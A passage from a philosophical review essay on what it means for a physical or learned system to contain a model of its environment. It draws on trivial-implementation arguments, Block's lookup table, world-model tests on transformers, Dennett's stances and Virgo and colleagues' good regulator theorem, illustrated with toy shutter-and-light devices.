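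Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers by retreating to a weaker claim. He argues that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states the automaton actually went through. Chalmers makes the same claim, but they disagree about whether a trace is enough for what people want from computation. A trace seems too little for a model, since Craik's organism needs its model to try out actions that it then does not take.

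### Restricting the mapping

According to Curtis-Trudel, philosophers have proposed counterfactual, causal, mechanistic, representational, information-theoretic, naturalness and pragmatic restrictions on the mapping, but have not clearly settled on any of them. The proposals that matter most for models are to accept only natural or causal relations, to fix the mapping in advance, to require a simple decoder, and to require that the system itself use the correspondence.

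Nothing physical unites *r*0 and *r*4 except that the light happened to be at 0 both times, so one objection is that the grouping is unnatural. Chalmers doubts that anyone can make this objection precise, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Virtual memory is also a problem for the objection. A computer can store the number 2 in many places, so the physical states in which it does so may form a scattered collection. Engineers accept the collection because the machine treats all its members alike, which they judge from how the machine works and could not learn from a list of natural physical properties.

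Requiring causal relations between states does not rule out the rock, because its states already cause one another. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that someone can map a rock onto the states of a mind, but that the rock will not then respond to interventions as the mind would. A flash resets the COUNTER to 0 from any number, and no event in the rock has a corresponding effect. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) requires independent outputs in response to distinct inputs, and points out that relabelling a wall's states afterwards does not create any. This requirement may suit a definition of intelligence, but it is too strict for models, because it excludes the COUNTER with its wire cut, which has no inputs to respond to but stays perfectly synchronized with the light.

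Fixing the mapping in advance rules out Putnam's rock as a model, because at tick 6 nobody has a label for whatever state the rock will be in at tick 7. The COUNTER's mapping, in which the stored number is the position, already covers every future tick. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* similarly uses order in time against Newman's argument. It proposes that, other things being equal, a structure derived from an earlier theory is inferior to the one that emerged as the observations came in.

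But a stopwatch passes this test. If it starts when the light is at 0 and advances by one at each tick, anyone who knows the light's rule can announce beforehand that a reading of *n* means the remainder when *n* is divided by 4. They could also announce a mapping for a light that runs backwards. Advance commitment rules out labels fitted to the results, but not labels worked out from knowledge of the environment. With brains there is usually no mapping to announce beforehand, so the nearest equivalent is to find one using some recordings and test it on others.

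### The length of the decoder

The rock's labels also take many bits to write down. Specifying one of four positions takes two bits, so the rock's table is 2,000 bits long for 1,000 ticks and 20,000 bits long for 10,000. The COUNTER's table has one two-bit entry for each of the four stored numbers, or 8 bits in all, however long the COUNTER runs. These totals leave out the description needed to recognize the physical states, which would be enormous for a rock.

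A long table can have a short description, so the comparison needs some care. The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, which Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* defines as the number of bits required to specify a Turing machine (an idealized computer) that reproduces a given message. A string of a million 1s has about the same complexity as the number 1,000,000, because that number and a short instruction to repeat are enough to produce the string. The light is just as regular, so if the rock's states come numbered in order, a short rule can replace the table: divide the state's number by 4 and take the remainder. But whoever numbered the states has then made the rock into a stopwatch. If the light jumped at random instead, almost no run of 1,000 ticks would have a description much shorter than 2,000 bits, and the rock's table would have to contain practically the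 whole run.

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* turns this into a formal test. An interpretation consists of a map from physical states to the states of an abstract machine and a map from the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. Anything that would happen in the machine must correspond to something that would happen in the system. Of the interpretations that meet this condition, the best is the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity.

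Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which makes little difference when one table keeps growing and the other does not. But when two decoders take 8 and 12 bits, switching languages can reverse their order. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, raises a more basic doubt. Simplicity is a property of form, whereas generalizing to new cases is a matter of function, and in interactive settings any link between the two depends on interpretation. Geiger and colleagues think we should choose restrictions that help us predict what a system will do in new situations, which is most likely when the decoder picks out states native to how the system works. They expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. This gives us a reason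 to prefer some decoders, but which ones we prefer then depends on what we want to predict.

### When the decoder does the work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a related argument about effort in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using the example of a waterfall. Its physics carries each of *n* possible initial states to a different final state. By choosing how to label these states, we can read the process as any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to *n*, including one that encodes good chess moves.

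Aaronson asks how we would use the waterfall to play chess. We would have to translate the position on the board into an initial state of the water, let the water fall, and translate the final state into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any procedure for these translations would have to solve the chess problem by itself. More exactly, he conjectures, but has not proved, that for any chess-playing algorithm that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't consult it and needs similar time and memory.

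Complexity theorists met the same difficulty in defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If a problem counted as hardest whenever a polynomial-time algorithm with access to its answers could solve all the others, every problem in the class would qualify, because the algorithm could solve the others without using those answers. Theorists therefore allow much less memory to the algorithm that translates one problem into another. Aaronson argues more generally that a claim of equivalence means something only if the translation is too weak to solve the problem alone.

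We can apply this test to the rock by taking it away. A person with the table of labels and a count of the ticks can still say where the light is, so the rock contributed only the count. If we take away the COUNTER, we can't use the rule "the stored number is the position" to find the light. For an environment as simple as the light, however, the test works only if we keep the decoder very weak, because almost any decoder with a memory could add 1 at each tick and track the light by itself.

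The argument also assumes that the inputs and outputs have a reasonable encoding. Aaronson admits this, but replies that every computational problem requires such an assumption. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if numbers were given as products of primes. That seems right, but we still have to specify which encodings are reasonable.

### Leaving the mapping to the system

If the system must use its states, the observer can no longer choose the mapping freely. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) argues that a rock in flight does not compute its trajectory, because the rock has no physically organized readout that depends on the states in question. The paper also requires a grouping of states that survives small disturbances, and transitions that match those of the abstract process. The IDLE COUNTER has no readout, but the COUNTER has one in its shutter, which ties a stored 2 to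 position 2. The order of the numbers fixes the rest of the mapping, since the number that leads to 2 must correspond to position 1, and so on around the cycle.

This looks like the best of the four restrictions for our devices, but it too can admit a table. Suppose an engineer builds a mechanism that recognizes each of the rock's 1,000 states and opens the shutter at the right ones. The mechanism needs one bit per tick, for open or closed, so the hardware now contains 1,000 bits of the labelling. The rock and the mechanism together resemble Cummins's car with its slotted card, and Shea accepts that the car exploits a correspondence. Someone who wants to exclude the rock but keep the car has to add a condition on the table's length or on how it got there. The requirement also assumes that we know what the device is for. If the shutter were supposed to open at position 3, we would say that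 the COUNTER's stored 2 corresponds to position 3, even though nothing inside the device had changed.

Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need to eliminate the rival mappings. He borrows an example from Gottlob Frege, in which a pile of cards has no number until we say whether to count cards or packs. The same pile is fifty-two cards and one pack, but that doesn't make counting trivial. Similarly, once we have said how to label a system's states, it is a real question whether they change as a given program requires. The worn COUNTER that skips from 2 to 0 fails under the ordinary labels, even if someone could invent other labels under which it succeeds. This account is sensible for devices whose labels we know, but it helps less with a brain or a trained network, where finding the right labels is most of the problem.

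The same problem affects every other criterion that doesn't restrict the mapping or is too weak. A powerful enough probe can compute the environment's state itself, an arbitrary alignment map can match any algorithm to a network, and an observer can attribute beliefs to a doorstop. Even a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model if the definition allows one-state models.

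## What behaviour can show

The behavioural criterion seems to avoid the problem of labels, because applying it doesn't require deciding what a system's internal states stand for. An observer only compares the system's outputs with its inputs, and what these mean is usually clear from the task.

People use three versions of the criterion, which differ in strength. *Task success* requires the system's outputs to be right in its usual conditions. *Correct prediction* requires the outputs to correctly predict what will happen next. *Continued success* requires the outputs to stay right when someone cuts off the system's input or changes the task.

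### The four devices in harder conditions

All four devices succeed at the task in normal operation, so under the criterion at this strength, either all of them count as containing a model or none do.

As built, none of them makes a prediction, because no output refers to a later tick. We could add a warning lamp that should come on one tick before the shutter opens. In the COUNTER, the lamp can come on when the number is 1, and in the BUFFER when the readings are "none, flash, none". The REFLEX can't work the lamp, because its sensor gives the same reading at positions 0, 1 and 3. In the IDLE COUNTER, the lamp works if the engineer connects it to the number and fails if she connects it to the sensor at 2. The test may therefore measure a connection that the tester added.

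With every sensor disconnected, the COUNTER keeps operating the shutter and the BUFFER soon stops, as before. The REFLEX and the IDLE COUNTER never open the shutter again, although the number in the IDLE COUNTER still keeps perfect time.

The ranking reverses if the sensors work but the light departs from its regular sequence. Here the light skips from 0 to 2 at tick 5 and then continues as usual.

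| Tick | Light | Shutter under REFLEX and IDLE COUNTER | Shutter under COUNTER and BUFFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | closed | closed |
| 5 | 2 | open | closed (wrong) |
| 6 | 3 | closed | open (wrong) |
| 7 | 0 | closed | closed |
| 8 | 1 | closed | closed |
| 9 | 2 | open | open |

The COUNTER makes two errors before the next flash corrects it. The REFLEX makes none, because it doesn't depend on where the light was before. A system with a model can therefore perform worse than one without, and an engineer should choose the REFLEX if the sensors are reliable and the light is erratic.

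"Continued success" is too vague a criterion until we specify which changes count. We might count only changes that leave the light's rule intact, since a model of the rule should help with those, but then we have to know which model we are looking for before we choose the test. A test that cuts the input can also miss a model that is there. A COUNTER that advanced only on receiving an explicit "none" signal would freeze when someone cut its wire, although it would contain the same four numbers in the same order.

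### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that no amount of correct behaviour is enough to show intelligence. He first makes the behaviourist's definition of intelligence as strong as he can, defining it as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that meets this definition but, in his view, has no intelligence.

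The machine works from a list of every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are sensible. Its programmers might write the list by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for the hour.

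The list also covers remarks that the interrogator never makes, so the machine would have responded sensibly to those too. Requiring correct behaviour in situations that didn't arise, as Chalmers does for state transitions, therefore doesn't exclude the machine. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and whose games are brilliant but aren't evidence of his own ability.

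*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, a good enough behavioural test could expose that lack.

The argument about intelligence also applies to models. A table that lists an output for every possible history of inputs can pass any test of limited length. Li and colleagues' tic-tac-toe program is such a table, and is small enough to build.

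Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table of stored conversations, is too large to build. He cites an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, and allows a hundred sentences to the hour. This gives 10<sup>1500</sup> hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber estimates that even a table the size of the universe would hold less than a minute of conversation. In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, he calls memorization the best argument against such tests but denies that a memorizing machine could pass one. Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the table works, but that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

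Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, because the behaviourist was analysing a concept. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English or allowing the machine as many lapses as people make, though he admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion. Adding "without an exponentially large table" to the definition would concede his point that the definition needs a condition on internal processing.

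Block seems right about that, but the size of the table still affects what behaviour can tell us about the inside of a physical system. If any table that produced the behaviour would be too large to exist, something more compact must be producing it. This evidence is stronger when the inputs are more varied. A table that gives the shutter's position for every possible sequence of flashes over 1,000 ticks needs 2<sup>1000</sup> rows, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, whereas the COUNTER needs four states. But if the light never leaves its cycle, the table has to store only one history for each starting position, and a few thousand rows are enough.

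Ruling out a table also doesn't show what the system contains instead. Block imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would type. It needs no exponentially large table and certainly contains a model, but the model is of your body, even if the conversation is about the weather.

### When the target is absent

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) offered working robots as evidence that a system can behave well without a model. The robots moved around ordinary offices without supervision. He built them from parallel "activity producers", each of which connects directly to the world through perception and action and interacts little with the others. Like the REFLEX, each producer can rely on current signals from the world.

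In 1994 the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio accepted this result but objected to generalizing from it. According to Facchin's reconstruction of their argument in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, every problem that such robots had solved came with a usable signal. A *representation-hungry* problem lacks one because its target is either absent or abstract. An absent target, like tomorrow's coffee, sends no signal. An abstract target, like things belonging to the pope, sends signals that are too varied or noisy to act on directly. The pope's ring and robe look nothing alike, so no single signal marks an object as his.

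In Clark and Toribio's own example, a high-ranking female macaque tends to support the monkeys that groom her when they get into fights. Other macaques avoid fighting a monkey they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming has stopped. The natural explanation is that they remember what they saw and know something about the hierarchy. But Facchin emphasizes that Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained such behaviour without representations, and left open that somebody might.

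His own reply is that the challenge wrongly assumes that agents generally can't get the information they need from their surroundings. In the shutter case, covering the sensor at 2 makes the light an absent target just when the shutter must open, so the REFLEX fails. But if a mirror at position 2 sends the light to a sensor elsewhere, the REFLEX works again. An observer who sees a system deal with an absent target must therefore check for unnoticed signals. Even if there are none, the system may be storing old signals rather than running a model. The BUFFER, for example, copes with a covered sensor at 2 by delaying the flash from 0.

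The philosopher Rick Grush proposed a stricter condition, which he took from control theory. When you reach quickly for a cup, feedback from your arm arrives too late to steer the movement. On Grush's account, the brain sends a copy of each motor command to an *emulator*, a circuit that works like the arm and predicts the feedback the arm will send. The brain can use this prediction at once and correct the emulator when the real feedback arrives, much as a Kalman filter corrects its estimates. It can also withhold the commands from the arm and drive the emulator alone, which is how Grush explains imagined movement. For him, the emulator represents the arm because it can run *offline* in this way.

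The COUNTER partly meets this condition, since it keeps going without the light. But unlike an emulator, it takes no commands, so it can only go through the light's usual course and can't show what different movements would lead to. Craik's organism needs that ability because it tries out alternatives before acting.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a system is running its model offline, without relying on current input. Someone who imagines reaching for a cup may not move at all, and an observer sees at most a later action that the imagining may have guided. Cutting off the system's input is a rough test, because it shows whether the system can run the model without input but not whether it ever does so unprompted.

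### Beliefs worked out from choices

The most precise way to attribute beliefs from behaviour alone comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage defines an *act* as a function *f* that assigns an outcome *f*(*s*) to each state *s* of the environment. For example, a bet that pays £10 if the light is at 2 and nothing otherwise is an act. He assumes that an agent ranks all possible acts and that the ranking obeys certain axioms. The ranking must be transitive, for instance, and if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, which act ranks higher must depend only on their outcomes in the other states.

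Savage proves that there is then a probability *P* over states and a utility *u* over outcomes such that the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when

E<sub>*P*</sub>[*u*(*f*(*s*))] > E<sub>*P*</sub>[*u*(*g*(*s*))].

Here E<sub>*P*</sub> is the probability-weighted average over states. Only one probability and one utility fit the agent's ranking in this way, apart from the choice of the utility's zero and unit.

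We can work out the agent's probabilities from its choices if we add a spinning pointer to the light. (The axioms need something like this because they require states that we can divide without limit.) Suppose the agent treats equal arcs of the dial alike. If it is indifferent between a bet that pays £10 when the light is at 2 and one that pays £10 when the pointer stops in a given quarter of the dial, its probability for position 2 is 1/4.

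None of the axioms mentions where the light actually is. An agent that gives position 0 a probability of 0.9 at every tick, while the light goes round as usual, can satisfy all of them as long as its choices are consistent. It has definite beliefs but a poor model of the light. To connect its beliefs to the environment, we need a further fact, such as that it wins its bets. Theorems that recover an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's policy therefore assume that the agent succeeds.

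Even the beliefs depend on an assumption about values. Suppose an agent is indifferent between £10 if the light is at 2 and £10 if it is anywhere else. We can say that the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, or that it gives position 2 a probability of 1/3 but values money twice as much when the light is there. Both descriptions fit, since 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1, and the same adjustment works for all the agent's other choices. Savage gets a single probability by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state.

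Attributing a belief in this way also means only that the device acts as if it had that belief. If we treat opening the shutter as a bet that the light is at 2, then in normal running all four devices choose as if they knew whether it was, so we attribute the same belief to the REFLEX as to the COUNTER.

### Different routes to the same intersection

Researchers have devised behavioural tests for sequence models, networks that predict the next item in a sequence. The simplest test measures how often the network's top prediction is a legal next step. Vafa and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that if a network permits exactly the legal next steps after every history, it has recovered the whole automaton. But a network that is nearly perfect at predicting legal steps may have recovered nothing. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks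 into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem from the theory of formal languages. In an automaton without redundant states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks that the network permits the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks that the network correctly identifies the continuations allowed after one but not the other. These continuations may be many steps long, so checking one step at a time can miss the difference.

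Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on routes through Manhattan between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes computed with randomly altered street lengths, and another from 91 million random walks.

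| Test | Shortest routes | Altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Current intersection, read by a probe | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression, precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

*Precision* is the share of real differences among those the network draws between two histories, and *recall* is the share of all real differences between them that the network draws. The network that learned from shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections, which looks excellent by ordinary standards, but it usually failed to treat two routes as equivalent when they led to the same place.

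The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To test whether occasional output errors could explain this even if the network had the right map, they added random errors to correct routes, at the rate the network made them, and drew a map from those. The second map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

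The scores also predicted how well the networks handled detours. At each step, with a certain probability, the researchers replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. At a probability of 1%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still completed about half its routes when the probability of a detour was 75%.

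Other tasks gave similar results. Two networks trained on the board game Othello did about equally well on the older tests. Only the one trained on synthetic games did well on the new tests, while the one trained on championship games failed once detours were introduced. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but scored 0.21 for compression.

A low score is good evidence that a network's outputs don't follow from one consistent map, but much weaker evidence about what the network contains. A probe could read the current intersection from the random-walk network 99% of the time, even though that network scored only 0.50 for compression. The IDLE COUNTER likewise contains a number that its outputs don't use. A perfect score wouldn't establish what a system contains either, because a table like Block's could store two histories separately and list the same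 continuations under both. The only objection to such a table would be its size.

### Orbits without gravity

A network that contains a model of its environment should also learn new tasks about that environment easily. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They first specify a candidate model as a rule that assigns a state to each input. Then they train the network a little more, or *fine-tune* it, on a small dataset whose answers depend only on the state, and check its answers to new inputs. They repeat this with many datasets. If the network has the candidate model, inputs with the same state should get the same answer, and inputs with different states should usually get different answers across the datasets. Both checks are necessary, since a network that gave every input the same answer would pass the first.

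In their main example, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (*R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999). In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When they fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets based on this state, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

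The researchers also tested the network on gravity directly. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses, *r* is the distance and *G* is a constant. They gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on a larger set of solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predicted forces. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). When they gave another predictor the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time.

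A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so nobody could work out the mass, and hence the force, from the positions alone. This could make the test unfair, but the fine-tuning data for the formula search partly compensated by including two true force values from each test system. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the formula they recovered from it was still wrong, with a force that fell exponentially with distance.

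The network may have learned something closer to Kepler's geometry than to Newton's forces, since Kepler also predicted orbits very accurately without explaining them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure remained unclear. The test can reject a candidate model, but as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to propose one first.

For Othello, the obvious candidate is the board. After learning to predict moves, the transformer scored 0.703 for treating inputs that lead to the same board alike, compared with 0.708 for an untrained one. The researchers then found that the set of legal moves fitted better. The networks they tested tended to group together boards that allow the same legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

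Grouping boards by the moves they allow does not give a homomorphism of the game, though we might call it a coarser model. Two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different moves one turn later, so a system that stored only the current group could not work out the next one. A network that predicts legal moves throughout a game must store more than the group or go back over the earlier moves each time.

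Passing the test would also leave open whether the network used its information about the environment before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the network's connections. Suppose an engineer wants the IDLE COUNTER to open its shutter at position 3. She can connect the idle number to the shutter, and the device will then do the new task perfectly. The REFLEX has nothing she could connect. The IDLE COUNTER's success would show that it contained usable information about the light, but its shutter did not depend on that information until she connected it.

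## States interpreted as beliefs by an observer

Whether the unused number in the IDLE COUNTER is *about* the light may seem to depend on the observer. Some researchers accept this for models in general. They treat a model as part of an observer's interpretation of a system, and hold that the system's dynamics rule out some interpretations but leave more than one possible.

### Stances and patterns

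The view goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict what a thing will do from the *physical stance*, by applying the laws of physics to its parts. We can also take the *intentional stance*, in which we ignore the parts, treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. A person playing chess against a computer does this when she expects it to save its queen, although she knows nothing about its circuits. Dennett thinks the intentional stance is worth taking when it improves our predictions.

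This leaves it unclear whether the beliefs are real or just convenient for whoever is predicting. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if we can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every element. For example, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to their neighbours, certain groups of cells called gliders travel diagonally. We can predict a glider's path without calculating each cell, unless something gets in its way. Dennett also says that two people may find different patterns in the same data because one accepts more errors in return for a simpler description, and that neither has to be wrong.

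By this standard, we have little reason to attribute beliefs to the COUNTER. Saying that it believes the light is at 2 and wants the shutter open there is no shorter than describing its four states. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a different test, which a system passes if its physical dynamics are consistent with an interpretation of it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. This test doesn't compare predictions, so a system can pass even if nobody gains anything by interpreting it that way.

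### From internal states to probabilities

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) develop a test of this kind for beliefs alone in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. An interpretation has two parts. One is a hypothetical environment, which they call the reasoner's model. It has hidden states *z*, and κ(*z*′, *s* | *z*) is the probability that it moves from *z* to *z*′ and produces the sensor reading *s*. The other is an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each internal state *x* a probability distribution ψ<sub>*x*</sub> over the hidden states. This distribution is the belief the observer attributes to the system when it is in state *x*.

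Together these determine what the system should expect next. In state *x*, it should give the combination of next hidden state *z*′ and reading *s* the probability

*P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*′, *s*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> ψ<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*) κ(*z*′, *s* | *z*).

Adding this up over all *z*′ gives *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*s*), the probability of the reading alone. Suppose the system can move to state *x*′ when it receives *s*. The interpretation is consistent if, for every such transition and every *z*′,

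*P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*z*′, *s*) = *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*s*) ψ<sub>*x*′</sub>(*z*′).

This is Bayes' rule. If *P*<sub>*x*</sub>(*s*) is positive, we can divide by it to find that the belief attributed to the new state must equal the old belief, carried forward one step and updated on the reading.

In one interpretation of the COUNTER, a stored *n* means the system is certain that the light is at *n*, and the hypothetical light moves as the real one does. When the number is 2, the system should expect the light to move to 3 without a flash, and if no flash comes, the number becomes 3. When the number is 3, the system should expect a flash, and a flash sets the number to 0. The interpretation is therefore consistent. A flash when the number is 1 has probability zero under this interpretation, so both sides of the equation are zero and any new belief is allowed. Virgo and colleagues compare this to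 logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

The condition doesn't refer to the actual light. If someone replaces it with a light that runs backwards, through 0, 3, 2 and 1, the COUNTER still receives a flash every four ticks. The beliefs remain consistent, but those attached to 1 and 3 are now false. We could also have interpreted 1 as position 3 and 3 as position 1 from the start, using a backwards light as the model. We can't use the shutter to choose between the two interpretations either, because both lights are at 2 when the number is 2.

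Virgo and colleagues (2021) give another case. A machine counts two kinds of input, called heads and tails. An observer can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias, or as deciding between two specific biases, for which only the difference between the counts matters. Suppose it has counted six heads and two tails. If every bias was equally likely at the start, it should give heads a probability of 0.70 on the next toss. If the coin's probability of heads was either two-thirds or one-third, each equally likely at the start, it should give heads about 0.65. We cannot tell from the counts alone which of these the machine "believes".

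The Bayesian condition is also sensitive to very rare errors. Suppose that, whatever its sensor reads, the COUNTER's number has one chance in a billion of jumping to any of the four values. It can then reach all four states from the same state and the same reading. Bayes' rule gives only one posterior for that state and reading, so all four states must stand for the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove that any finite machine in which every transition is possible on every input has only trivial interpretations, in which the belief never changes. The condition depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Since real hardware occasionally fails, exact consistency is probably too strict for real devices. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning.

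### Beliefs as sets of possibilities

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo and colleagues replace probabilities with sets and consider only deterministic systems. The map ψ now assigns to each internal state *x* the set ψ(*x*) of environment states that the observer takes the system to consider possible. A set with one member represents certainty, and the empty set represents contradictory beliefs.

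The consistency condition can be derived by imagining a person who knows only that the environment is in some state in a set *B*. She takes an action *a* and receives a sensor reading *s*. She can then work out where each state in *B* would have led after *a*, and discard any that would have produced a different reading. The remaining states are the ones still possible. She may forget some of what she knows by adding other states to this set, but she may not remove any.

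Let *f*(*z*, *a*) = (*z*′, *s*) mean that action *a* takes the hypothetical environment from *z* to *z*′ and produces *s*. As before, *r*(*x*) is the system's action in state *x*, and *u*(*x*, *s*) is its next state. The map ψ is consistent if, for every *x* and *s*,

{*z*′ : *f*(*z*, *r*(*x*)) = (*z*′, *s*) for some *z* in ψ(*x*)} ⊆ ψ(*u*(*x*, *s*)).

The COUNTER meets this condition with ψ(*n*) = {*n*}. The REFLEX also meets it, although its states lose information. A Moore machine's action must depend on an internal state, so we treat the REFLEX's latest sensor reading as its state, which is either "fired" or "silent". Let "fired" stand for {2} and "silent" for {0, 1, 3}. If the sensor is silent twice in a row, the light must be at 0 or 1, because it reaches 3 only from 2, where the sensor would have fired. The REFLEX can't record this, so its state still stands for {0, 1, 3}. The condition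 allows the state to include 3, because that only adds a possibility.

### Reading beliefs off a regulator

A regulator is a system that keeps something within a desired range. Virgo and colleagues represent this range as a *good set* *G* of acceptable pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the system's state and *y* is the environment's. For the shutter, these are the pairs in which the number is 2 exactly when the light is at 2. Because each pair includes the system's own state, *G* can also represent an animal's need to keep its body temperature steady.

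The system is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* *R* with three properties: *R* has at least one member, every pair in *R* is in *G*, and every pair in *R* always leads to a pair in *R*. If the system and its environment start in *R*, they stay in *G* forever. For the COUNTER, *R* can consist of (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).

The theorem is that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that update consistently and under which its goal is always satisfied. To prove it, let ψ(*x*) be the set of all *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*, and φ(*x*) the set of all *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *G*. The observer interprets φ(*x*) as what the system wants in state *x*.

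1. Take any *y* in ψ(*x*), so that (*x*, *y*) is in *R*. The system acts, the environment moves to some *y*′ and produces a reading *s*, and the system moves to *u*(*x*, *s*). The new pair is also in *R*, so *y*′ is in ψ(*u*(*x*, *s*)). Every environment state that is still possible is therefore in the new belief, as consistency requires.
2. Since *R* has a member, ψ(*x*) is not empty for at least one *x*, so the system can start with beliefs that do not contradict themselves.
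3. Since *R* lies within *G*, every ψ(*x*) lies within φ(*x*). Whatever the system considers possible satisfies its goal.

Each step also works in reverse, so if we start from such beliefs and collect all pairs (*x*, *y*) with *y* in ψ(*x*), we get a regulating set.

The proof is short because *R* and ψ contain the same information. If we write *R* as a table with a row for each internal state, each row is a belief. The theorem therefore doesn't reveal any mechanism beyond the one that keeps the system within *G*. It also leaves a choice, because a regulator can have several regulating sets. If the number is 0 or 1 while the light is at 3, the shutter is correctly closed, and at the next tick a flash sets the number to 0. We can add these two pairs to *R*, and this gives different beliefs:

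| Number in COUNTER | Belief from the four matching pairs | Belief from the largest regulating set | Light positions that satisfy the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 3 | 0, 1 or 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 3 | 0, 1 or 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0, 1 or 3 |

Virgo and colleagues describe their result as a theorem that every good regulator has a model, but they admit that the model may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has one state, no sensors and only one thing it can do, and holds the door open by being there. However complicated the environment and the regulating set are, the doorstop has one unchanging belief, which is that the environment is in *R*. They don't think we should take this belief seriously, although it is always consistent, because whatever is in *R* stays in *R*.

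Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until one is left. Her beliefs change with what she finds out, which depends on what she does. Many systems lie between these two, and the paper leaves open how to measure the difference. We could count distinct beliefs, but the count wouldn't show whether the system uses them. It would be one for the doorstop, two for the REFLEX and four for the COUNTER. For the IDLE COUNTER, it would be four if we include its number in the interpretation and two if we use only its working sensor, and both interpretations are consistent and satisfy its goal.

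### The free energy principle and its blankets

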